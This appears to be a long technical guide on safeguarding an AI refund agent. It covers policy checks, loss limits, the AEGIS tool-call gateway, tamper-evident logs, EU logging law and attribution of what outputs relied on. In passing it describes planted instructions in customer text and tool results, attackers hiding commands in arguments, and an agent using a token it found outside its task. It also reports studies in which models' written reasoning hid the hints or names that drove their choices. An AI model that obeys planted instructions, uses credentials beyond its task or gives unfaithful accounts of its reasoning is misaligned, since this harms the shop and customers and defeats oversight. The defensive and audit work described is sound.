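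Uchibeke's published refund policy would miss some of this. It requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and compares them with fixed limits. Its rules can't use any outside state, so they would accept a $60 refund for a lamp that the shop had already replaced. The reason code has to be on an approved list, but if the model fills it in, it can pick one that passes. Palumbo and colleagues' rules for a simulated shop go further by tracking each order's original payment method as the agent looks up and changes orders.

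The check can confirm that this customer bought the lamp, that it was delivered and that the shop hasn't already refunded it, but no database records whether the lamp was broken, so the shop has to rely on the customer's word. It could require a photograph for refunds above a certain amount, or limit how many refunds one customer can receive in a year. Some dishonest claims will still get through, as they do when people handle refunds.

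Records can also mislead the check. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language with a mathematically verified core for writing agent policies, warns that a trusted look-up tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. The check should therefore read fields that customers can't edit, such as price and delivery status, and ignore free-text notes.

### How much the shop could lose

Suppose that every other check fails and the agent pays out wrongly as fast as it can. The limits still bound the loss:

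maximum loss = limit per refund × refunds per hour × hours until payments stop

With refunds of up to $200, at most 50 refunds an hour and two hours to detection, the loss before detection is at most $200 × 50 × 2 = $20,000. Halving any one of these numbers halves the bound, but the drawbacks are quite different for each.

| Limits | Calculation | Maximum wrongful payments | What it costs the shop |
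|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 × 50 × 2 | $20,000 | |
| $100 per refund | $100 × 50 × 2 | $10,000 | Staff handle refunds between $100 and $200 |
| 25 refunds an hour | $200 × 25 × 2 | $10,000 | No more than 600 automatic refunds a day |
| Detection within 30 minutes | $200 × 50 × 0.5 | $5,000 | Somebody has to respond to alarms day and night |
| All refunds together limited to $4,000 an hour | $4,000 × 2 | $8,000 | Some refunds wait when several large ones arrive together |
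| Detection only after 30 days | $200 × 50 × 720 | $7,200,000 | |

Detection time matters most here because it has the widest range. The last row shows the bound if nobody looks until the monthly accounts. The two hours also have to include the time it takes to stop payments. If someone notices after two hours and needs another 30 minutes to switch the agent off, the bound is $25,000.

The limit on total dollars is probably the most useful. The shop receives about 83 refund requests an hour on average, so a limit of 50 refunds an hour delays honest customers whenever the shop grants more than 60% of requests. A limit of $4,000 an hour would allow about 66 refunds at the average of $60. Replacing the limit of 50 with this one would let the shop refund more customers each hour and would reduce the maximum loss from $20,000 to $8,000, because a run of $200 refunds uses up the allowance more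 than three times as fast as ordinary refunds do.

The bound holds only if the code counts refunds correctly. If the counter resets on the hour, a problem that lasts from 10:59 to 12:59 can use three hourly allowances, which allows 150 refunds and a loss of $30,000. A rolling limit, which counts the previous 60 minutes, avoids this. All copies of the agent have to share one counter, or four copies could pay out four times as much. Refunds with an unknown outcome have to count too, since the money may have moved. *Agenra* does this by counting each attempt against the quota once its monitor lets it through, even if nobody knows whether the attempt succeeded.

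Many published tools don't yet keep totals across calls. Uchibeke's example credential includes a daily limit of $25,000, but his tool evaluates each call independently, and he acknowledges that someone could split a large payment into small ones. A draft of the next version adds running totals. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of authorisation mechanism on whether they limit cumulative use, and none scored better than partial. But they consider such limits less urgent for a single agent with preset tools inside one organisation. That seems wrong for an agent that pays out money. Their requirement mainly concerns information that becomes sensitive as it accumulates, which is hard to measure, whereas a shop only has to add up dollars. Brokers already apply comparable limits to trading programs before orders reach an exchange.

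The $20,000 covers only the payments themselves during an incident that somebody notices within two hours. It leaves out:

- Slow errors. If 1% of 1,200 automatic refunds a day were wrong, at $60 each, the shop would lose $720 a day without setting off any alarm. After 30 days that is $21,600, more than the supposed maximum.
- Costs around the payments, such as fees, goods that customers keep, and staff time spent recovering money.
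- Harm to customers, including people whom the agent wrongly refuses and anyone whose address it reveals in a reply.
- Payments through another route, for example by a different program that holds the same key.

### AEGIS, a published example

Yuan and colleagues built AEGIS, a general-purpose tool that holds a model's tool calls for checking before they run. After a developer adds two lines of code, AEGIS intercepts calls in any of 14 agent frameworks and sends each call's name and arguments to a separate gateway.

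The gateway first extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, because attackers can bury a command where a shallow check would miss it. If there is too much text to extract, it treats the call as suspicious. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands, attempts to reach files outside a permitted folder, and personal data. It gives the content of the arguments priority over the tool's name, so giving a dangerous tool a harmless name doesn't help an attacker. Finally, it applies the operator's own policies, written as schemas. It blocks any call that breaks a policy and holds any that looks high-risk for up to five minutes so a person can review it.

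The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This was on a local deployment, so a gateway in another data centre would take longer. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a cloud service, excluding network time, and Palumbo and colleagues report less than one millisecond for the check alone in their customer-service tests. The model itself usually takes at least a second, so speed is not a good reason to leave out the check.

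All six of the 500 harmless calls that were wrongly blocked were database queries containing the word OR, which also appears in a common attack. The refund tool doesn't accept database queries, so the shop can't assume that 1.2% of its own harmless calls would be blocked. The share could be close to zero, or much higher if customers' messages contained phrases that resemble attacks.

For refunds, the bigger problem is that AEGIS's policy step receives only the tool's name and arguments, at least in the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues publish. It could enforce a $200 maximum but couldn't check who owns an order. AEGIS's built-in rate limit is 100 requests a minute for each agent. At $200 a refund, one agent could make $2.4 million of wrongful payments in two hours, so the shop would need its own limit.

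Patterns are also easy to get slightly wrong. One sample policy blocks database commands such as DROP and DELETE, but lists them only in capitals. Schema patterns are normally case-sensitive, so the policy as printed would miss "drop" and "delete", which database languages treat as the same commands. The scanning step might still catch them.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can't stop a call that bypasses it. An agent that can run its own programs and read the payment key could contact the payment company directly. Keeping the key inside the payment service prevents this.

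### Whether tight limits make the agent useless

An agent with enough restrictions does nothing useful, as the $0 limit in Uchibeke's contest shows. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks with planted attacks, Palumbo and colleagues' rules reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But when nobody was attacking, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. The rules restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted material, and many genuine tasks probably require it to act on something in an email or a document.

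The same tool had the opposite effect in customer service. Palumbo and colleagues gave three models 164 airline and retail tasks, four times each, with the company's policy always in the prompt and enforcement either on or off. Enforcement raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. When the tool blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then take one that the policy allows. The retail improvement is small and the customers were simulated, but the results show no sign that enforcement hindered the agents.

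The difference seems to come from how precisely someone can write the rules. "Refund only to the original card" rarely stops an honest customer, whereas "do nothing risky after reading an email" stops many. Precise rules are easier to write for the refund agent than for a general assistant, because the shop's developers know in advance what the agent is for. If nobody can state precisely when an action is allowed, that is a reason to leave the action to staff, since a monitor can enforce only the rules in its policy.

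It is also harder to rule out false blocks than to demonstrate attacks. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports a monitor that blocked every violation and interrupted none of 200 harmless conversations, 50 in each of four case studies. That is a good result, but if the true rate of false blocks were 1%, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none in 200 conversations. At the shop, a 1% rate would mean blocking 20 honest customers a day.

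A request above the limit can go to staff instead of being refused, so a tighter limit means more work for staff and a wait for more customers. The shop can estimate the extra work before it turns the agent on by counting how many of last year's refunds would have exceeded the proposed limits. For example, if 3% of 2,000 daily requests exceeded $200, staff would handle 60 and the agent could handle the other 1,940.

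## Recording every output and every action

The shop needs its own records of what the agent did, both to check whether its limits behave as last year's refunds suggest they should and to investigate any refund that turns out to be wrong. A *trace* is the linked record of one action from instruction to outcome. Logging is complete if every action, and every output that could have led to one, has a trace from which someone who wasn't there can work out what the model received, what it produced, the results of the checks and what changed.

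### What each trace contains

| Item | Example for one refund | Why a shorter record isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's message, login and time | A summary might leave out a planted instruction |
| Context | The full text the model received, or a reference to a permanent copy | The order and the returns policy may have changed since |
| Versions | Exact model, prompt 14, policy check 7 | A change to any of them could explain a change in behaviour |
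| Sampling settings | Temperature 1 | They affect how much the outputs vary |
| Raw output | The model's text before parsing | The parser discards malformed output |
| Proposed call | `request_refund`, order A-5512, "arrived_broken" | It shows how the code interpreted the output |
| Check result | Accepted, with the rule and the values it used | "Accepted" alone doesn't reveal that the check read an old price |
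| Approval | Who approved it, when, and what they saw | A name alone doesn't show whether the reviewer saw the problem |
| Execution response | The payment company's refund number, or its error | The shop needs the number to find the payment later |
| State before and after | Order not refunded, then refunded $60 | The model's reply to the customer doesn't prove that anything changed |

The context is the easiest item to record badly. If the log says only that the agent read "the returns policy", an investigator will find today's policy, but the model may have read last month's. The shop can store the full text each time, or a reference to a copy that nobody can overwrite. References save space because the standing instructions are the same in all 2,000 daily requests. Even a perfect copy of the context shows only what the model received, not which part influenced the output.

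The shop also has to save the output itself, since running the model again on the saved context may not reproduce it.

Logging only successful calls would be misleading. Suppose the model requests a refund with the reason "changed_mind", the check rejects it because the return period is over, and the model tries again with "arrived_broken" and succeeds. The log would show only the second call, which would look like an ordinary refund for a broken lamp. Each attempt therefore needs its own record, numbered within the trace, even if the parser couldn't read it. Rejected calls may also be the earliest sign of an attack, since an attacker will probably fail several times before succeeding.

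### Saving the intention before acting

If the shop's code called the payment company first and wrote its log entry afterwards, a power cut between the two would leave a payment with no record. A safer order is:

1. Save the intended action and the check's decision.
2. Send the request to the payment company.
3. Save the response.
4. Reconcile, which means comparing the log with the payment company's own list of refunds.

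After the third step, the log might contain:

```
09:14:02  intended  refund R-8841  order A-5512  $60.00  accepted
09:14:03  outcome   refund R-8841  paid, payment company's no. 7719
```

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for agents that marks each record as written before, during or after the action. The first version had no such mark, and Sharif acknowledges that a log written entirely after the event could comply with that version without showing that any check had prevented anything. The August revision requires a record both before and after any payment by a system that EU law classes as high-risk.

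The process can still die at any point:

| When the process dies | What the log contains | Has the money moved? |
|---|---|---|
| Before saving the intention | Nothing about a refund | No |
| After saving the intention, before sending the request | An intention with no outcome | No |
| After sending the request, before saving the response | An intention with no outcome | Possibly |
| After saving the response | An intention and an outcome | Yes, if the response confirms it |

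If the process crashes just before or just after sending the request, the log doesn't show whether the request was sent. After a restart, the code should find every intention without an outcome, look up each refund number with the payment company, and save the result as a new record marked as recovered. If the payment company has no such refund, the code should wait and check again, because the request may still be in progress. Sending the request again could pay the customer twice unless it carries an idempotency key, a unique identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once.

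This recovery works only if the payment company stores the shop's refund number with the payment. The shop should confirm that before relying on the procedure.

### When the record can't be saved

To *fail closed* is to refuse an action when a required check, record or approval is unavailable. If the log is full or unreachable, the code should refuse to send refunds. A two-hour logging failure would then delay about 167 requests, and staff could explain the delay to customers. If the code kept sending refunds, the shop could lose the full $20,000 that its limits allow in those two hours, with no record of why. An attacker who broke the log could also get refunds that nobody could investigate. A refund can wait, but an agent that closes a valve during a gas leak might need to act even when the log is unavailable.

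The code should treat a record as saved only when the storage system confirms it. Sharif lets agents that take more than 1,000 actions a second save records in batches and compute their hashes later. The shop receives one request every 43 seconds, so it has no reason to accept the risk of that delay. Sharif estimates that the extra work takes about two milliseconds a record, including a digital signature.

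Failing closed can't stop a refund if storage breaks after the payment company has received the request. The code can still stop sending further refunds until somebody has repaired the log and determined whether that one went through.

### Hash chains

Someone who can edit the log could change a $95 refund to $45 without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code. With SHA-256, the usual choice, the code is 64 characters long, a small change to the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

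In the chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous record's hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. For three records:

- h₁ = H(h₀ || r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ || r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ || r₃)

A toy function shows the effect. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund in dollars, keep the last two digits, and start from 00. (Anyone could cheat this function, which is why real systems use something like SHA-256.)

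| Record | Hash when written | Hash if someone changes the second refund to $95 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: $60 | 60 | 60 |
| r₂: $45 | 65 | 15 |
| r₃: $120 | 75 | 25 |

An auditor who recalculates the hashes gets 15 for the second record, finds 65 stored beside it, and knows that something has changed.

A more careful editor would also replace the stored hashes with 15 and 25, making the chain consistent again. Someone could also delete the last record, which leaves a valid chain ending in 65. The auditor can catch either change only by knowing that the chain once ended in 75. The shop should therefore regularly send its latest hash to somebody who can't edit the log, such as its accountant. If it sends one every hour, nobody can rewrite older records undetected, but the records of about 83 recent requests remain exposed at any time.

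Sharif's format and AEGIS, Yuan and colleagues' checking tool, both use SHA-256 chains. AEGIS also signs each record with the agent's secret key. This stops an intruder without the key from forging records, but not someone at the shop who has it. Sharif's format starts a new chain for each session, so if every refund request is its own session, someone could delete all the records of a request without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends saving each session's final hash in a separate system, which would reveal the deletion if the session had lasted long enough to produce one.

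A hash chain provides no evidence about events that nobody recorded, and it protects false records as well as true ones. In Sharif's invented example of a £500 transfer, one record is marked as written before a look-up, yet it includes the time the look-up took, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. A real log with the same contradiction would pass every hash check.

Records are less likely to be false if the component that writes them isn't the one they describe. Sharif allows an agent to keep its own log in low-trust settings but warns that it could omit or alter entries. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a separate proposal, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, and the agent never holds the key. The shop's payment service is a good place to record refunds because every payment has to pass through it. The model doesn't need a tool for writing to the log.

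### Matching the log with the payments

The payment company's list of refunds is the best test of whether the shop's own record is complete, because neither the agent nor the shop's developers write that list. The shop should compare the two every day by refund number, checking that each refund in one also appears in the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that the log shows 1,204 paid refunds for a day and the payment company lists 1,205. It would be easy to dismiss one missing refund, but matching them individually might give:

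| Result | Number | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| In both lists | 1,202 | |
| Only in the payment company's list | 3 | A crash, a refund that staff issued by hand, or another program using the key |
| Only in the log | 2 | A refund that the bank later rejected, or code that misread an error as success |

The totals differ by one, although there are five discrepancies. Searching the log for each payment finds payments that were never logged, which a hash chain cannot detect. Searching the payment company's list for each log entry finds logged payments that never happened. For refunds that appear in both, the code should also compare the amount and the card. A refund sent at midnight may fall on different days in the two lists, so the periods compared should overlap by a few hours.

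Refusals don't appear in any payment list, so the shop can check them by matching incoming customer messages with traces. Each of the 2,000 daily requests should end in a payment, a refusal, a referral to staff or a recorded failure. The shop can check other actions in the same way, using the mail server's list to confirm which emails went out and the database's access log to confirm which orders the agent read.

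Staff should also test the comparison by occasionally issuing a $1 refund directly through the payment company and checking whether the next report flags it. Daily reconciliation would reveal the use of a stolen payment key within about a day. It wouldn't catch a mistaken refund that the agent recorded properly, such as the one for the lamp that wasn't broken, because the records would match.

### Two published formats

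Sharif's format is a draft, not a standard. It is posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The "Standards Track" label at the top reflects only the author's intention. The IETF lists the first version as an individual draft with no stream, meaning that it had not entered any of the IETF's publication routes. The current version expires on 19 February 2027. One of its required fields, a trust level, comes from another of Sharif's drafts.

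Other proposals compete with it. Another IETF draft links intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across several systems, and IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a format for records of agents' conversations. It is too early to build a log around any of them, but an organisation that saves the items listed above can convert them later if a standard emerges.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises how programs report on their own operation, mainly so that engineers can find faults and delays. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies this to model calls. (A span is the record of one operation.) The project labels these conventions as in development. It has since moved them to their own repository, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*. The software vendor TrueFoundry warns developers not to treat the field names as final.

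| Item | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry's record of a model call |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Optional hash | Text, off by default |
| Model version | Optional | Recommended |
| Prompt version | Only the agent software's version | Text of the standing instructions, off by default |
| Sampling settings | No field | Recommended |
| Raw output | Optional hash | Text, off by default |
| Proposed call | Tool name and a hash of the arguments | Inside the output text, off by default |
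| Check result | Required, with optional reasons | No field |
| Approval | Optional | No field |
| Execution response | Outcome and a hash | Only if the code returns it to the model; off by default |
| State before and after | No field | No field |

The two formats have different gaps. OpenTelemetry covers the model call well. It has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the exact version that responded, which matters if a provider updates a model behind a general name. But under the default settings, an operator will have a count of the words processed and not the text itself. The conventions also let tools shorten long messages, which could remove a planted instruction, and they allow for systems that keep only a sample of their records. Keeping one trace in ten is sensible for measuring delays, but it would discard 90% of the evidence about refunds.

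Sharif's draft covers the decision and the action, but it bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit record. An auditor can use their hashes to prove that a saved message is the one the model received, but can't recover a lost message from its hash. Sharif proposes keeping the text in a separate store, with tighter access and a reference to each audit record. The worked example also leaves out the payment service's response. It records that the £500 transfer succeeded, but an auditor would have no transaction number to look for in the service's list.

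The shop could sensibly use OpenTelemetry's field names for the model call, turn on text recording, and write its own linked records for the check, the payment and the order's state.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

European law makes some logging compulsory, though probably not for the shop. *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields for only one category, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance.

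The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, meaning organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires of them.

These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public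 authorities' systems, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Refunding a lamp doesn't resemble the Act's high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives decisions on public assistance benefits as an example of such a use, so an authority that used a similar agent to grant or refuse benefits would have to keep logs. The Commission states that the Act imposes no requirements on systems outside the regulated categories, though chatbots should tell people that they aren't talking to a human.

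Operators should check the law rather than rely on a log format presented as compliant. Sharif's August revision still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the logging duties begin, although the postponement was already in force. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which contains no retention period, and wrongly says that Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards.

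### Storage, privacy and deletion

If one request's trace takes 40 KB, 2,000 requests a day produce 80 MB, or about 29 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Sharif's records take only 0.5 to 2 KB each because they contain hashes instead of text. If every customer attached a 2 MB photograph, the shop would store another 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year. A business that pays out up to $120,000 a day can afford even that, so cost is a poor reason to leave the text out.

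Privacy is a better reason. Customers' complaints include addresses, card numbers, and personal details such as a parent's recent hospital stay. The shop needs some of this to investigate a refund, but most of its staff have no reason to read it. Support staff could see the decision and the amount, while only a few investigators could open the full text. The system should record who opens it and why, every time.

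The log should leave out passwords and keys, because investigators don't need them. A program that logs complete requests to the payment company will copy the payment key into the log, where more people and programs can read it. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and a log containing keys could easily become another such file. Before saving each request, the shop should remove the credentials and anything else that looks like a card number or a key. It can test this by sending a fake key through the system and searching the logs for it. The agent should have no access to the log. If the shop uses a model to summarise traces, that model will also read any instructions planted in them.

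Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, just as tampering would. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted record with a tombstone, a short note that keeps the record's position, its original hash and the reason for deletion. Verification software then has to accept the break because the note accounts for it. So anyone who can write tombstones can destroy evidence and give a lawful-looking reason, although the deletion remains visible.

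The shop can mostly avoid this problem by keeping customers' text out of the chain and chaining only its hash. It can then delete the text without changing any record in the chain. But someone can still work out a short text from its hash. As Sharif writes, a hash of an action's full content can't be reversed, but someone can hash guesses until one matches. If order numbers consist of a letter and four digits, and there are ten possible reasons for a refund, there are only 2.6 million possible calls, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds. To prevent this, the code can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

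How long to keep the text depends on how long mistakes take to find. Thirty days is too short for a shop that finds some errors only in its monthly accounts, and a customer may dispute a refusal months later. Six months of full text takes about 15 GB and would probably cover most disputes. After that, the shop could delete the messages and keep the amounts, decisions and refund numbers for its accounts. Somebody has to be able to suspend deletion of traces needed for an open investigation, and the suspension should have an end date so that the shop doesn't keep those customers' messages forever.

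## Tracing what an output relied on

Suppose the shop comes to doubt the $60 refund for the broken lamp and opens its trace. The context contained the order record, the returns policy, a note saved from an earlier conversation and the customer's message. An investigator could ask three different questions about them:

- What information was available? The saved context shows this.
- What changed the output? Answering this takes an experiment, in which somebody alters one source and runs the model again.
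- What does the model report having used? Its explanation is testimony, and it may be wrong.

Information available to a model doesn't always affect its output. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested agents that traded stocks over past periods, where remembering what happened next would give a model an unfair advantage. The model did remember the periods but didn't use those memories when it traded. According to the paper, this may not hold for an agent asked other questions.

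*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that cause a model to make a statement from those that support it. If the model misreads the returns policy and approves a refund that the policy forbids, the policy caused the mistake but doesn't support it. An investigator who looked only for supporting passages would miss the one they most need to see.

### Keeping the source attached to the value

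*Provenance* is the recorded origin of each piece of information in the context or in a tool call's arguments. The shop's code should attach it at the moment it reads something, because reconstructing it later involves guesswork. Each document, saved note and tool result needs an identifier, a version, the time the code read it, and some indication of who could have written it. For the lamp, the record might be:

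```
refund R-8841
amount     60.00           orders/A-5512, revision 3, price_paid, read 09:14:01
card       original        orders/A-5512, revision 3, original_card, read 09:14:01
delivered  28 Sept 2026    carrier record C-3307, read 09:14:01
eligible   yes             returns-policy, version 12, in force from 1 Sept 2026
reason     arrived_broken  chosen by the model after reading message M-20417
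```

The first four lines are exact because ordinary code produced them. It copied the price from the order and checked the delivery date against the 30-day limit in version 12 of the policy. The policy's start date matters because a customer who bought the lamp in August might be entitled to version 11's terms.

The last line is weaker because the model chose the reason, and the record shows only what was in its context by then. If the shop also used the model to decide who was eligible, the fourth line would be just as weak, since it could show that version 12 was in the context but not that the model followed it.

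Without such a record, an investigator might search the context for "60" and find it in the order record, the confirmation email and the customer's complaint. These matches wouldn't show which copy the model used.

The origin of a saved note is especially easy to lose. A note that reads "this customer gets free returns" might be the model's summary of something the customer claimed. If the code labels it only as "memory", the claim looks like a fact about the account. The note should keep the identifier of the original message and be trusted no more than that message. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, reached a similar view after running 3,505 agents that traded with users' own money. They kept memory short, recent and labelled by source, because the market and the users' settings had changed since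 older text was written, and retrieving it often made the agents more likely to invent things.

A calculated value depends on all of its inputs. If a customer reports that one of two lamps broke and the shop refunds half the price, the amount comes partly from the order record and partly from the complaint. If a model reads ten sources and writes something new, any of them could have affected the result, so an accurate record of what it relied on has to list all ten unless the shop runs experiments to rule some out.

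### Running an influence test

In an influence test, a tester removes or replaces one source, runs the agent many times with and without the change, and compares how often it takes each action. The tester has to simulate the tools so that no money moves, and should use the same model version and settings as in the trace.

Suppose the customer's message contained the sentence "Your colleague already approved this on the phone." The shop runs the case 50 times with the sentence and 50 times without it. (These figures are invented.)

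| Message | Runs | Refund requested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| Without the sentence | 50 | 28 | 56% |

The difference is 26 percentage points. Because the model's output varies from run to run, some of that could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the shop repeated the whole test, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 50 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.089

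The 95% range is roughly the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 9 to 43 points. The sentence very probably matters, but the test measures only roughly how much.

A single run of each version would be nearly useless. Even if the sentence had no effect and the agent requested a refund 82% of the time either way, the two runs would disagree about 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, the shop would need about 1,000 runs of each version, which together equal a normal day's requests. If the shop tested 20 sentences and none had any effect, about one would still look significant at the usual 5% level, so the shop should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs.

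Even with a clear result, nobody can tell from the trace whether the sentence caused a particular refund. The agent requests a refund in 82% of runs with the sentence and 56% without it. Assuming the sentence never prevents a refund, it made the difference in about 26 of every 82 refunds, or 32%.

Replacing a source often reveals more than removing it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested methods for telling whether a model took a claim from a retrieved passage or already knew it from training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, removing one passage scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored 0.619 to 0.751. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage weakens every possible answer at once instead of forcing a choice between them. If a test version of the agent fills in the amount itself, the shop could replace the $60 price in the order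 record with $75. If the amount changes to $75, the record influenced it, and if it stays at $60, the model is getting the number from somewhere else.

### Sources that interact or repeat each other

Changing one source at a time can mislead when two sources work together. Suppose the policy allows returns for 30 days, with a separate clause allowing 60 days for presents, and a customer writes on day 45 that the lamp was a present. The refund depends on both the clause and the remark. A price that appears in both the order record and the confirmation email has the opposite pattern, because either copy is enough. With invented figures:

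| Sources in the context | Refund requested (present clause and customer's remark) | Right amount requested (order record and email) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% |
| Only the first | 10% | 90% |
| Only the second | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

Removing the clause lowers the refund rate by 80 points, and so does removing the remark, but removing both also lowers it by only 80, so adding the two effects would overstate their influence. Removing either copy of the price changes nothing, so an investigator who removed only one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the model used neither. Testing all four combinations of keeping or removing each item in a pair avoids both errors. With ten sources there are 1,024 combinations, so the shop would have to test a sample.

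Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long reports full of charts and tables, in which earlier researchers had marked where each answer appeared. In their main sample, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact somewhere else. Among financial reports it was 14 of 26. When they hid the marked place, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 30 of 32 questions correctly, but it answered only 17 correctly when they hid every known copy. Across four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the marked place was hidden but became wrong when every known copy was hidden.

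Those percentages come from 25 to 32 questions per model, and a language model found most of the copies, with people checking a sample. Whatever the percentages, hiding one copy, the other or both can't reveal which one the model read, as Yuan, Yao and colleagues note. At the shop, this matters only if the copies differ or a customer can edit one of them, which is another reason for the policy check to take the price from the database.

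### How well automated attribution works

*Context attribution* methods estimate the influence of each part of the context automatically. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, works in four steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random set of them, and calculate how probable the model's original output would be with what remains.
3. Repeat with other random sets, at least 32 times in the published tests.
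4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present. Each sentence has a weight, and the fitting method pushes most weights to zero.

A large weight means that including the sentence made the output much more likely. Calculating the probability of one fixed output is quicker than running the agent repeatedly and counting its actions. The method needs few rounds because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, and in one example with 98 sentences, 32 rounds were enough.

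The formula adds up separate effects, so it hides the difference between two sources that are both required and two that can replace each other. A simple additive fit to the table above, for example, would give each source 40 points in both columns. That is still better than giving two copies of the price no credit.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 rounds, it matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing one sentence at a time and reading the model's attention weights (internal numbers that control how much each word influences the others). When an attacker planted an instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

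Later tests on harder problems were much less favourable. In *Cited but Unused*, ContextCite scored 0.507 on one model at distinguishing reliance on the passage from reliance on prior knowledge, with a range of 0.413 to 0.605, so it may have been no better than guessing. A successful planted instruction is probably the easiest case to trace, because it leads to output that nothing else in the context would produce.

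In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on agents' actions, which is closer to what the shop needs. They point out that one action can have several origins. When an airline agent cancels a booking, the decision to cancel may come from the company's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the customer's first message. Their method therefore takes both the action and a question about it, such as which policy governed it or where the number came from. Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions.

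| Method | Right source ranked first |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, on three small models | 37% to 42% |
| Best large commercial model, reading the whole history | 60.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' full system | 64.5% |

ContextCite needs the model's exact word probabilities, which is why *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran it on a local server. Most of the actions in Liu and colleagues' test came from GPT-4.1, which outsiders can reach only through an API, so they ran ContextCite on small open models as stand-ins, which put it at a disadvantage.

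An error rate above one in three is too high for deciding who was at fault, but the method could still save an investigator time, because each of the small models in Liu and colleagues' system put the right source among its top five between 81% and 87% of the time. They state that their method traces an action through the visible history, which doesn't establish what happened inside the model. For the refund's amount, the shop's provenance record is more accurate and takes less work to use. Attribution is more useful for the choices the model made itself, such as the reason code.

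### What the model reports having used

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is the easiest way to look for a cause. Some tools depend on it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, then works backwards from a bad answer to the earliest cause. The method treats the reasoning as the main evidence, because an agent often names the document it is following. If the reasoning leaves out the real cause, the method can easily miss it.

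A model's written reasoning can omit information that influenced its answer. To test for this, researchers in Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models put hints about the answer in test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning usually didn't mention it.

MEMEbench (2026) found something similar in choices about money. It tests whether trading models judge memecoins (cryptocurrencies with joke names) by their names. Barton and colleagues rebuilt live trading situations from market statistics and rotated the coins' names through them, so the same figures appeared under different names. Over 18,560 calls and 383 names, the models chose coins named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data. The pattern was similar in Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen.

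Rotating the names is a strong design because a difference between names can't come from the figures beside them. But Barton and colleagues summarise the result in a few sentences and don't give the size of the effect, so we know there is a bias but not how much money it would move. A name may even be a sensible reason to buy a memecoin, since there is little else to attract other buyers. The problem is that someone reading the explanations wouldn't have learned that names mattered.

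Other tests find that names change decisions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model could see which stocks and dates it was trading. When it could, returns were 1.3 percentage points higher on average, and the portfolio moved more closely with the market in 38 of the 43 pairs. Both differences arose because the agents bought more stock. In a LessWrong post, *do llms have opinions about other llms and do they act on*, the labels were names of AI models, and names from Google's Gemma family changed 34 of 126 decisions from merging to testing.

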